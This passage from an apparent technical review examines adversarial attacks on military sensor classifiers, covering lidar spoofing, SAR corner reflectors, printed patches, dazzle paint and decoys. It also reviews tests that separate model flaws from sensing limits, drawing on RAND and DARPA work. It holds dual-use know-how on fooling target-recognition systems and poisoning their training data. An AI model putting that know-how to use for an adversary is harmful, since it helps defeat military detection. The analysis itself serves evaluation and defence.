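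The camera image still contains some evidence of distance. A car 1.8 metres wide spans about 10° of the view at 10 metres but only 2.6° at 40 metres. If the false points place a distant car close to the camera, the car looks too small for that distance, and a system that accepts the nearer position has a weakness in its model. For a small change in distance, the difference in size might be too slight to reveal the error.

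Hallyburton and colleagues' result also depends on the lidar, because their attack assumes that the attacker can place points in a chosen pattern, which Sato and colleagues achieved only on the VLP-16. On that lidar, the attack may be more effective than reported, because Sato and colleagues found that Hallyburton and colleagues had assumed much larger position errors than a good spoofer produces. On lidars with random timing, the spoofed points would scatter.

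A single physical object can also affect several sensors at once. Cao, Wang and others attacked fused perception this way in a 2021 study, *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, cited by Xie and colleagues. An object's shape determines both its outline in a photograph and the positions of its lidar points, so the camera and lidar are not independent defences against an attacker who controls the shape. A heat sensor or radar might add evidence that does not depend on shape alone.

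Sun and colleagues tested two existing detectors that combine a three-dimensional view of the lidar points with a view from the sensor's own position, in which occlusion is easier to see. Fake cars fooled them as often as they fooled a detector without the second view, because the three-dimensional view dominated the decision. The team then built a network that first estimates from the sensor's view whether each point belongs to a vehicle. This cut the attack's average success rate to 2.3% but lowered average precision on real cars by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

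Other defences compare sensors that measure different things. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) studied vehicles that use lidar to work out their own position. False lidar points can make such a vehicle register movement that has not happened, but its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, do not depend on laser light. Comparing the lidar and inertial measurements exposed the spoofing and reduced the error in position. Inertial sensors cannot identify an object ahead, however, so target recognition needs a second sensor that observes the same object and that the attacker cannot control in the same way.

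## Tests that tell the two kinds of weakness apart

When a classifier fails under attack, the defender cannot tell from its error rate alone whether to change the software or the sensor. Several tests can help, most of which give the same altered measurements to a different decision rule. Such tests can prove that the model is at fault, but not that the sensor is.

### Why success proves more than failure

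Let *E*ₘ be the model's error under attack, and *E*ᵣ the error of any other rule that receives the same measurements and faces the same attacks. The irreducible error, *E*\*, is at most *E*ᵣ, so

excess error = *E*ₘ − *E*\* ≥ *E*ₘ − *E*ᵣ

If a network misclassifies 60% of attacked images and another rule misclassifies 15%, at least 45 percentage points of the network's error were avoidable. The comparison has to include every class, because a rule that always outputs "tank" makes no mistakes on attacked tanks but mislabels every truck.

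If the second rule also errs on 60% of the images, the tester learns only that the irreducible error is at most 60%. Testing ten more rules that do no better would not lower that limit. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained a network to withstand attacks on photographs of planes, birds and ships. At one attack strength, they could not get its error much below 60%, although guessing would give 67%. Larger networks helped little or not at all. Yet they calculated that the lowest possible error on those photographs under the same attack was close to zero. The calculation covered only 3,000 photographs, and a rule that sorts those perfectly might fail on new ones. Still, someone who saw only the networks' results could have wrongly concluded that the attack had destroyed the information needed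 to tell the classes apart.

To prove a sensing weakness, a tester has to find a permitted attack that makes the measurements of the two classes overlap. Let TVₐ be the total variation distance between two equally likely classes under one such attack. No rule can err less than (1 − TVₐ)/2 against it, so the irreducible error lies between two limits:

(1 − TVₐ)/2 ≤ *E*\* ≤ *E*ᵣ

Finding a better rule lowers the upper limit, and finding a more damaging attack raises the lower one. In the worked example with a shift of 1, both limits are 15.9%, so the exact value is known. For a real radar, the limits may be far apart.

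### Retraining on the attack

In this test, the defender adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data, retrains the model and tests it on attacked examples it has not seen. If the error falls, the measurements still contained information needed to recognize the target, and at least that much of the original error was avoidable. If the error stays high, the cause may be the training method or the type of network. In the lidar experiments described earlier, retraining removed only a small part of the error caused by fake cars, while a check for occlusion removed nearly all of it.

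A fall in error can also mislead, because the retrained model may have learned to ignore one pattern and still fail against others. The usual safeguard is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the defender changes the model again, the tester has to construct a new attack that accounts for the change.

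The same paper recommends scoring each image against the most damaging of several attacks. Suppose that one attack fools a model on 40% of images and another fools it on a different 30%. The average fooling rate is 35%, but an adversary who can choose the attack for each image succeeds on 70%.

A defence that survives a weak adaptive attack may still be vulnerable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. The developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences, usually with simpler attacks than the developers'. No single method worked against every defence, so they concluded that testers cannot automate this work.

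One of the thirteen defences made the network's output change so erratically that its gradients gave an attacker no useful direction. Adversarial examples still existed, but an ordinary gradient search could not find them. A tester who relies on such a weak search will underestimate the model's error, and therefore the upper limit on the irreducible error. This problem does not arise if the attack is a single fixed pattern, because the tester has nothing to search for.

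How well retraining works also depends on the quality of the attack. If the attack used in training often fails to find the model's errors, the model will not learn to withstand a stronger one. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combining adversarial training with another technique were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Such tests cannot cover every attack. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes testing a model against every possible backdoor trigger as intractable. It recommends making the training data hard to tamper with and monitoring the model's performance in use.

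### Trying another classifier

A tester can also give the attacked measurements to a network of a different design or to a non-neural classifier, such as a template matcher. If one of them does better, its error is a new upper limit on the irreducible error for that attack. But it may do better only because the attack was made for the first network, so the limit applies to an adaptive adversary only if the tester also attacks the second classifier directly.

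If every network fails, the measurement may have lost the information, or the networks may have learned the same mistake from the same data. Zhang and colleagues at RAND showed how strong the effect of similar data can be. They trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs with 73% accuracy, then attacked it with different amounts of knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
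|---|---|
| The network's weights | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker with no access to the network, its design or its training data did nearly as much damage as one with full access. The RAND team suggested that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that an attacker's substitute network ends up very similar to the real one. Blurring the photographs used to train the substitute weakened the attack by only two percentage points. A tester who saw one attack defeat several independently trained networks might blame the photographs, but a fast gradient attack of this kind usually leaves the object recognisable to a person.

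MSTAR makes this error more likely because, as Lemeire and colleagues point out, all its images of a given class show the same physical scene. Results from networks trained on it may therefore not be independent evidence, even if the networks have completely different designs. A high transfer rate is not a sign of a sensing weakness either, since Cui and colleagues found that some of their simulated attacks worked better on other networks than on the one they were built for.

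A better comparison uses a network trained on different vehicles of the same types, recorded in other places and preferably by another radar. If this network labels the attacked images correctly, the training data that the first networks shared probably caused their failure. If it mislabels them, the tester first has to check that it can classify the unaltered images, because networks often perform badly on unfamiliar scenes.

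Switching to a template matcher does not remove the problem if its templates come from the same recordings. In earlier experiments, several recognition methods could use MSTAR's background. A matcher that compares the image with predictions from a computer model of the vehicle would be more independent, if those predictions were accurate.

### Comparing with random changes of equal strength

Another test compares the attack with random changes of the same strength. If the random changes do much less harm, the attack's success depends on its particular arrangement. In the SAIPAS simulations, optimised reflectors did much more harm than random ones, and a flaw in the network is a plausible explanation.

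But a large gap does not prove a model weakness. In the earlier example of an image with 100 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.2 towards the other class raised the error to 50% for every rule. If the shifts have the same size but random directions, they mostly cancel, and the best rule's error rises only from 2.3% to 2.5%. The attack produces this gap without exploiting a flaw in any model. A good decoy can do the same, since it imitates a tank only if its parts are in the right places.

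If random changes do as much harm as the attack, the model may be fragile in general, or the changes may be strong enough to hide the target. Retraining the model on the random changes could help distinguish these cases.

The calculated attack and the random noise must also be equally strong. The RAND team compared a calculated attack on speech recordings with ordinary static. A program that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on the original recordings, 70% under the calculated attack and 56% with static. But the attack was designed to fool a different program, which transcribes speech, and its changes were meant to be inaudible. The comparison can help someone choose between the two methods, but it does not measure how much the attack's structure contributed to the errors.

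### Asking a trained analyst

Tests can also compare the model with people. If people can identify the object in an attacked photograph, the photograph still contains the necessary information. For sound, the RAND team found that lowering a recording's sampling rate cut speaker-identification accuracy from 82% to 32%. They report that a 10% reduction in the rate was unnoticeable to the human ear but already lowered accuracy significantly. This suggests a model weakness, though a stronger test would have asked listeners to identify the speakers.

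Human readers are a poor baseline for SAR. According to the RAND team, reading these images requires highly trained analysts. An analyst can tell the MSTAR vehicles apart, but a layperson probably could not, so untrained volunteers might fail on attacked and unaltered images alike. Their errors could not then be used to judge the attack. Even a trained analyst may see only a greyscale picture on a screen, while a program can use the phase and small differences in brightness that the screen does not show.

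Even analysts who do worse than a network on unaltered images can show that some of its errors under attack were avoidable. Suppose that analysts misidentify 30% of unaltered images and 35% of attacked ones, while a network misidentifies 1% and 80%. At least 45 percentage points of the network's error under attack were avoidable. If the analysts instead misidentified 85% of the attacked images, their results would not show whether the network's errors were avoidable.

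The test also requires that the analysts and the network receive the same information. Analysts who know where a unit is based, or who can look at yesterday's image, have more to work with than the network. Their success would show that the extra information helps, but not that the attacked image alone was enough to identify the target.

### Adding a viewpoint, a band or a sensor

If a second measurement identifies a target that the first one did not, the second contains the necessary information. The first may have contained it too, because a new viewpoint can defeat an attack on the model as well as supply missing information.

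The RAND team attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patterns could make a detector report the Jeep as two objects. Once the drone climbed above about 100 feet (30 m), the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly and the effect disappeared. The Jeep was in plain view at the lower height, so the failure there was a model weakness, even though raising the drone stopped it.

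More data also tend to reduce errors when the model is already working as well as it can. In the worked example with a shift of 1, a second independent reading halves the irreducible error. To learn whether the first measurement was at fault, the tester must therefore look for a better rule that uses that measurement alone. The second measurement is more useful for checking an explanation. If the tester believes a decoy matches a tank in only one radar band, a radar in another band should separate them.

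When adding a sensor does not help, the cause may be how the system combines the data. The RAND report describes a fatal accident in 2018, involving no attack, in which an Uber test vehicle with lidar, radar and a camera struck a pedestrian. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded her previous positions each time, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the vehicle's path. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions. US accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision, so the sensors had supplied enough data.

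### Checking physical consistency

Real scenes obey rules that an attacker may break. The lidar occlusion check uses one such rule, and others relate a vehicle's height to its radar shadow or its measured speed to its change in distance. If an attacked measurement breaks a rule that every real scene obeys, software could use that to distinguish it from a real measurement.

How much this helps depends on the attacker's aim. If the attacker has created a false target, recognising that the object is impossible gives the right answer. But if the attacker has disguised the signature of a real tank, it only gives a warning, and the tank may remain unidentifiable. A report of "possible interference" therefore doesn't show that the measurement is sufficient to recognise the target. Testers also have to count false alarms, because a check that rejects every unusual scene would catch all the attacks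 but also reject many real vehicles.

An attack that passes the measurement satisfies the rules in the test but may break others. A check can also seem more effective than it is if the simulated attack was unrealistic. For example, software that rejected images with scatterers in radar shadow would do well against SMGAA, but an adversary using real reflectors would never produce such images.

### Simulating both classes and measuring the overlap

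None of the tests so far can prove a sensing weakness. To prove one, the tester has to show that an attack makes two classes produce measurements that are identical or too similar to separate reliably. This requires an accurate forward model of the sensor, including its noise.

The tester first fixes which changes an adversary could make to the scene. The next step is to simulate many tanks and trucks from different angles and on different ground, and apply one of the permitted attacks. Each attacked tank can then be paired with a truck that produces a similar measurement. If the noise in each pixel is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest possible error in telling the two scenes of a pair apart is

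Φ(−*D* / (2σ))

Here *D* is the distance between the two measurements without noise, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared differences over all pixels. Φ(*z*) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of *z*. The average over all pairs is a lower limit on the error for the whole set, because a single rule used for every pair cannot do better than the best rule for each pair.

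Suppose a tester forms 100 pairs. In 30 of them, the attack brings the measurements to within 0.2σ of each other, so the lowest possible error is 46%. In the other 70, the measurements are 6σ apart and the lowest possible error is 0.1%. The average is about 14%, so no classifier can have a lower error rate on these scenes under this attack. Training a network on the simulated images would not establish such a limit, because the network's failure would not show that every classifier must fail.

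If the attacker can alter the recorded data directly, the tester can use the pairing method of Bhagoji and colleagues. They used a standard matching algorithm to find the largest set of pairs among 2,000 images from each of two classes. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, showed that a matching calculation of this kind can also yield the optimal attack. The tester could then judge whether anyone could carry out that attack.

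With more than two classes, an attacker might be able to make three or more vehicles look identical, and checking every such group quickly becomes too slow. For three classes, Dai and colleagues found that calculating the minimum error from pairs alone gave the same result as including groups of three, as long as that error was below about 40%. Pairs may therefore be enough for a first estimate.

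In some cases, mathematics can replace simulation. A theorem in *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) concerns an attacker who can change a limited number of pixels by any amount. It assumes that the evidence about the class is spread evenly over *d* pixels, with each pixel carrying less of it as *d* grows. A good classification rule can almost completely compensate if the attacker can change far fewer than √*d* pixels, but if the attacker can change far more, a suitable attack removes all information about the class and no rule does better than guessing. For an image of 16,384 pixels, √*d* is 128, less than 1% of the image. This is only a rough guide, because the result holds exactly only as *d* grows without limit.

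An overlap in a simulation proves a sensing weakness only if the simulation is accurate. A forward model that leaves out reflections between the turret and the hull might make a tank and a decoy look identical when a real radar could tell them apart. Comparing some of the simulated measurements with real recordings would help find such errors.

Finding no overlap between classes in a sample is only weak evidence that the full range of possible images has none. Two images of real ground differ in thousands of random details, so even images of the same vehicle may be far apart, and a sample of a few thousand may contain no close pairs. When Bhagoji and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change, their classes were so well separated that they learned little from the calculation.

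### RAND's reflector experiment

In the RAND team's corner-reflector experiment, described earlier, simulated reflectors on the vehicles cut the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32, and Zhang and colleagues brought it back to 56 by retraining. Nearly all the loss from this fixed pattern was therefore a model weakness. Mean average precision is not an error rate, but the same reasoning applies because a better rule scored higher on the same scenes. The reflectors might still have removed information that neither detector used. For example, a much better detector might score 80 without reflectors and only 60 with them.

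Retraining may have worked partly because of how the team made the images. If a simulation adds the same reflection to every vehicle, the differences between vehicles stay the same, and a program that recognises the reflection could subtract it. Retraining might recover less of the lost accuracy with real reflectors, which can also block or distort the vehicle's own echo.

Reflectors at random places in the scene did not disturb the detector, but they were not an equally strong control because most of them would have landed on empty ground. A fairer comparison would have put the same reflection at random positions on the vehicles. This could show whether the detector was sensitive to a reflector at one particular point or to any bright spot on a vehicle.

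The team did not report results for other types of detector, analysts or a second radar view. They note that simple image processing can find the bright spots, and that a user could then send a camera to look at the site.

They also did not test an adversary who adapts to the retrained detector. They searched for the most damaging positions for three reflectors on a few images, but only against the original detector. Repeating the search against the retrained detector would show whether it had learned to recognise vehicles under reflectors in general or only under the pattern in its training data. Until someone does this, the retrained detector's score of 56 applies only to that pattern.

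The team also did not test reflectors large enough to hide a vehicle completely. Such a test would need to simulate a brighter reflection, the blocking of the vehicle's echo, random variation in the reflection and the limits of the receiver. Increasing the brightness alone would not be enough, because adding the same reflection to the images of a tank and a truck leaves the distance *D* between them, and therefore the calculated overlap, unchanged.

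The stored image can lose information too. Suppose software scales each image so that its brightest pixel is 255, then rounds every pixel to a whole number. If the reflector's amplitude is 1,000 times that of the vehicle's brightest point, the whole vehicle rounds to zero. No classifier could recover the vehicle from that image, but the original radar data might still contain it. If so, the defender could solve the problem by changing how the system stores images.

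The table sets out what a tester can conclude from each method.

| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the attack | The fall in error was avoidable, so it was a model weakness | Nothing is proved | The model may have learned only one pattern, or the test attack may be weak |
| Try another classifier | The difference in error is a model weakness | Nothing is proved | Shared training data can make every classifier fail |
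| Compare with random changes | If they do less harm, the attack depends on its arrangement | If they do equal harm, the model is fragile or the target is swamped | A perfect imitation also depends on its arrangement |
| Ask a trained analyst | The difference in error is a model weakness | Nothing is proved | Analysts may find SAR images hard to read even without an attack, or may have extra information |
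| Add a viewpoint, band or sensor | The combined data identify the target | The software may combine the data badly | The first measurement may have been sufficient |
| Check physical consistency | The measurement differs from those of real scenes | The attack obeys the rules tested | A warning does not identify the target, and the check may raise false alarms |
| Simulate both classes | An overlap proves a sensing weakness if the simulation is accurate | Finding no overlap proves little | The simulation may omit differences that a real sensor records |

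## Does machine learning add to what an adversary could already do?

Even a proven flaw in a model may be of little use to an adversary who already has jammers, chaff and decoys. It matters only if it gives them a new capability or makes an existing one cheaper. Zhang and colleagues at RAND argued in 2022 that flaws in models for SAR do neither.

### RAND's argument

The RAND team imagined a near-future search for a valuable enemy asset, using aerial cameras, SAR and intercepted communications. Analysts have time for only a small percentage of the data. Software therefore examines all of it, combines the detections and passes the positive ones to people for confirmation. The enemy wants the software to miss the asset. The argument about SAR then runs as follows:

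1. An adversary cannot normally alter recorded data, because that means breaking into the defender's network. An intruder who got that far could launch more destructive attacks.
2. The adversary must therefore change the scene or the signal. Printed patches, the usual physical attack on cameras, are impractical because they depend on distance and viewing angle.
3. Corner reflectors can degrade recognition in SAR images, but the defender can retrain the network to recognise vehicles under them.
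4. Transmitters that insert false information into a SAR image exploit radar itself and fool people as well as software. An adversary who has one gains nothing by aiming at the software alone.
5. Learned recognition therefore adds no weakness to SAR that an adversary would exploit in the field.

The team's conclusions differed by data source. For intercepted speech, it concluded that AI could add risk. FAKEBOB, a published attack on speaker recognition, needs only the system's outputs and succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when its developers played it over the air. But researchers typically test such attacks in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

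### The Jeep and the drone

The evidence on printed patches comes from the test with a Jeep and a drone mentioned earlier. Zhang and colleagues filmed the Jeep in foliage and high desert from up to 400 ft (122 m). They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of three detection networks. They made the patches printable and designed one patch to work at several sizes. Two of the networks were trained on satellite images of built-up areas, and the third on drone images of a Humvee in a desert.

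In a digital test, the patches cut detection to nearly zero on all three networks. The team had pasted them into images from the networks' own training datasets, so printing, sunlight and an unfamiliar landscape could not weaken their effect. On the real Jeep, the printed patches only caused errors in where the networks located the vehicle, and they had no such effect above about 100 ft (30 m).

RAND published example frames but no detection rates for the printed patches, so it is unclear how much of the digital effect remained at low height. The three networks were also poorly suited to the task because none had a class for Jeeps. One often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch, though all three located it in most of the frames.

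The team inferred that a patch meant for distant surveillance aircraft would have to be at least as large as a football field, which only a nearly stationary target could use. Distance alone does not determine the size, however. An object of width *w* at distance *R* covers

*n* = *wF* / (*Rp*)

pixels, where *F* is the focal length of the lens and *p* the width of one pixel on the camera's chip. A vehicle and a patch on its roof shrink together, so a lens long enough to show the vehicle in detail may show the patch too. RAND's scenario puts the aircraft about 250 km away, more than 8,000 times the height at which the patches failed. No aircraft carries a lens that much longer than a drone's, so the vehicle itself would cover far fewer pixels than in the test.

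The team recommends a network that can recognise targets at the smallest possible size, because this forces the adversary to build very large patches. But an image with fewer pixels contains less of the detail that distinguishes a tank from a truck, so relying on such images could lower the excess error under attack while raising the irreducible error.

A patch that worked would still fail sometimes. If it fools the network in 99% of frames, the network detects the vehicle on average once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. RAND considers this enough for a clever program to track the vehicle. The 3.3-second figure depends on errors in successive frames being independent, but the vehicle and the viewing angle hardly change in a thirtieth of a second. If the outcome changed only once a second, the average wait would be 100 seconds, during which a truck at 50 km/h travels 1.4 km. The program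 would also have to tell these rare detections from false alarms.

### Whether the data are out of reach

In its first premise, RAND treats access to the data as all or nothing. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes Nathaniel Bastian, who manages research on military AI security at DARPA, as saying that the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the process that develops the model are vulnerable, as well as the model itself. An adversary who cannot enter the network during an operation might have corrupted a training file a year earlier.

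Some of these routes require no intrusion. The presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists changing the environment to poison training data. For example, an adversary could park vehicles in misleading surroundings where the other side is likely to photograph them. Older recognition software could also suffer from bad reference images, but a network that learns from many thousands of pictures gives an adversary more opportunities.

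An intruder might prefer a subtle attack to the most destructive one. Wiping a server alerts the defender at once, whereas a small change that hides one vehicle might go unnoticed for months. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder could alter data subtly and remain in the network, but they excluded such attacks from their study because these depend on a cyberattack. Their conclusion about SAR therefore does not cover subtle alterations made by an intruder.

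### Weak attacks can still be cheaper

Transmitters allow a stronger attack, but a weaker one may still be useful if it is easier to carry out. A reflector needs no power and, unlike a transmitter, does not have to track the radar. If a few reflectors can deceive a network in a way that would otherwise require a transmitter, using the network makes deception easier.

It is uncertain whether they can. RAND's retraining restored the detector's score, but only against one fixed pattern. RAND also relied on the adversary being unable to control the viewing angle. In the later SAIPAS simulation, however, the reflectors often worked without knowledge of that angle, though they have not been tested against a real radar.

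A network can also be easy to attack and still leave the defender better off. Suppose that analysts can look at 5% of the images and recognise 90% of the targets in those images, so they find 4.5% of all targets. Software examines every image and finds 80% of the targets without an attack, but only 30% under attack. Even under attack, it finds more than six times as many targets as the analysts. Its advantage is smaller if the adversary uses the attack to protect the few targets that matter most.

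### Decoys and false alarms

The RAND study by Zhang and colleagues covers only hiding. They left decoys for future work, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. But they noted that a large number of false detections could take up so much of the analysts' time that the defender would have to ignore the software.

This omission matters because of the assumption that people see only a small share of the data. Suppose the software raises 120 alerts a day, 20 from real targets, and the analysts have just enough time to check them all. If the adversary sets out 480 decoys that the software accepts, the analysts can check only one alert in five and will confirm about four of the 20 targets. The adversary has protected the other 16 without hiding them. RAND replies that the defender can immediately retrain the software on confirmed false alarms, which would help as long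 as the images still distinguish the decoys from real targets.

Russia has used decoys on a large scale against air defences since 2024. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes unarmed drones that carry a Luneburg lens, a sphere that sends radar energy back towards its source, so that they resemble armed drones on radar. According to media reports, these decoys make up half of the drones launched. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. The lens would deceive a radar operator as well as it would a neural network, so the decoys support RAND's view that older methods remain effective.

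Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and founded a company that develops decoys, wants armies to aim deception at automated classifiers as well. He describes the effect on classifiers as proposed rather than observed, and expects a network to recognise a decoy's signature once trained on confirmed examples.

In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, RAND researcher Edward Geist disputes the expectation that AI will make hidden forces such as mobile missiles easy to find. He argues that the side hiding them can use AI to plan its deception. This argument does not depend on a flaw in any network. If planning makes the measurements of real and false targets overlap, no classifier can eliminate the resulting errors using those measurements. But Geist's argument is about what future systems could do, and it cannot be used to estimate how large the overlap would be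 for a particular sensor.

False alarms and missed targets can also damage trust in the software. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) examines how attacks on military AI could affect trust, escalation and the ability to identify the attacker. These effects might arise even if attacks rarely succeed, because a commander who suspects interference may disregard a correct warning.

### Updates, human review and fusion

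Zhang and colleagues expect the defender to recover quickly from a successful attack. They compare the situation to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the side that noticed a failure and replaced the equipment sooner gained the advantage. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and distributing new software takes hours. The time needed to notice the attack varies greatly and depends partly on luck.

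The delay before anyone notices an attack could easily be the longest. If an attack hides vehicles for 60 days before it is noticed and the repair takes 10, an instant repair would cut the exposure only from 70 days to 60. RAND concedes that attacks that hide objects are difficult to notice because they are meant to leave no detection.

Human review has the same gap, since people in RAND's scenario check only positive detections. They never see a vehicle the software misses unless they also inspect images with no detections. If one in 1,000 of those images contains a hidden vehicle, an analyst who checks 200 at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one.

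Keeping spare networks ready worked badly as a faster remedy in RAND's test on small photographs. Three networks, each trained on a third of the data, were 10% to 12% accurate under an attack made without inside knowledge, compared with 18% for a single network trained on all the data. Shuffling the pixels before they reached the network made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 20%.

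RAND's other main reply is sensor fusion. A printed patch that fools a camera would not fool SAR, so the adversary has to deceive several sensors. An attack can still succeed if it avoids open disagreement between them. The rule for combining reports determines how many sensors the adversary must fool. If any one of three sensors can raise an alert, the adversary must fool all three to hide a target but only one to make a decoy work. If two must agree, fooling two is enough to do either.

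### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, Ukrainian channels published pictures of Russian military trucks with bold black and white stripes, according to Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026). The stripes resemble dazzle camouflage, which the British navy painted on ships from 1917 so that German submarines would misjudge the ships' course and speed. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that Ukraine was then attacking supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, partly with the US-made Hornet drone. A later picture showed a truck with swirls instead of stripes. According to an article from *The Economist* in Infobae, some Russian drones now have dazzle patterns too.

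The claim that the paint can confuse AI is an inference from how neural networks learn, since the pictures do not show the paint's effect. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that unfamiliar patterns would certainly affect a detector's performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that the paint makes the trucks unlike the images the classifier trained on. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because the other side can retrain the classifier on thousands of new images, though the Russians can then change the paint again.

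De Cubber also pointed out that a military detector might be easy to evade in this way because its developers want it to be selective, so that one trained on military buses does not attack school buses. A detector that accepted trucks of any colour would be harder to fool with paint, but it might also select more civilian vehicles on roads that soldiers and civilians share.

Other experts doubt that the paint works. УНИАН's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* reports Ukrainian analysts' view that dazzle was effective only for large ships at long distances and makes practically no sense against machine vision. The naval history is weak evidence either way, because those patterns were meant to disguise a ship's course, whereas an unfamiliar pattern might stop a network from recognising a truck at all.

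The paint's effect depends largely on what the software does. RFE/RL describes a reported attack sequence in which an operator selects an object that AI may have flagged, and the Hornet then flies at it. Painted stripes might prevent the software from flagging the truck, but a person watching ordinary video can easily see them. Once the operator selects the truck, the software only has to follow it, and a bold pattern could make that easier. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, said a human always authorises the strikes. According to Infobae, people still steer most combat drones.

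The effect of the stripes also depends on the sensor. Libertad Digital reports that the paint's colour doesn't affect thermal cameras because they detect the truck's heat. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* cites the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, which says an operator using such a camera might not notice the stripes. This is broadly right, but black paint absorbs more sunlight than white, so on a sunny day the stripes could appear as warmer and cooler bands. That difference would fade at night.

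None of these reports gives a measured effect on a detector or on truck losses. Losses alone would be hard to interpret. Vesti.bg cites 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. Suppose that in a month with as many strikes, one truck in ten was striped. About 13 of the trucks hit would be striped if the paint did nothing, and about seven if it halved the risk. But even if the paint did nothing, seven or fewer would be striped about one time in 20. The Russians might also paint the trucks that use the most dangerous roads, which would hide a real benefit.

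A direct test would run the same detector on images of striped and plain trucks taken from the same distances and angles. If it missed more of the striped trucks in images where a person could still identify them, the extra misses would be due to a weakness in the model.

### Tyres on aircraft

Pictures of Russian military aircraft with tyres on their wings appeared in 2023. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as an example of concealment from AI. According to RFE/RL, she said that "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" identifying a plane with tyres on its wings.

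Libertad Digital goes further and reports that US officials confirmed the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles. Moore's quoted remark is about computer vision models in general and includes no example of a missile that missed and no error rate. Her position makes the remark more than a guess from photographs, but it is not a measurement of an effect on a weapon.

Unlike stripes, tyres add material with its own shape and temperature, so they could also change what a thermal camera records. RFE/RL notes that Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. A painted aircraft is an ordinary decoy, and a sensor that measures height could expose it.

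### DARPA's field tests

Controlled trials could provide the measurements that are missing from the war. In March 2025, Bastian presented SABER, a DARPA programme to attack military AI systems in realistic conditions. He said that nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and DARPA's *SABER* gives this as the reason the security risks of battlefield AI are largely unknown. The tyres had been in use since 2023, but their effect had not been measured, so they do not contradict Bastian's claim.

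DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that earlier demonstrations took place mostly in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and knew the model's internals. SABER is planned to last two years, with four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, nine months with drones and a final review. The attackers may combine physical changes, cyberattacks and electronic warfare with attacks on the model.

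The programme scores an attack by its effect on the whole system. For a ground vehicle, *P* is its average speed under attack divided by its speed without one. The attacking team's effectiveness is

*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

where *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, both on a normalised scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. Suppose that the weights are equal and an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 km/h, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.4, *R* is 2. The programme's final goal is to raise *R* by 40%. The team could reach it without slowing the vehicle any further, by roughly halving the time and cost. A higher score would then mean a cheaper attack, which is relevant to RAND's question, but not a more damaging one.

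DARPA was still awarding contracts in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported one worth $3.9 million in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes physical attacks and field tests. Neither DARPA nor the contractors appear to have published field results by early October 2026.

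The results may not show whether learned recognition helps an adversary. Bastian's plan excludes traditional electronic attacks that do not work through the AI, so it does not include a direct comparison with ordinary jamming. The planned sensors include cameras, thermal imagers, lidar and radar on the ground vehicle, and cameras with optional thermal imagers on the drone. The plan does not list SAR, so the exercises would not test RAND's conclusion about it.
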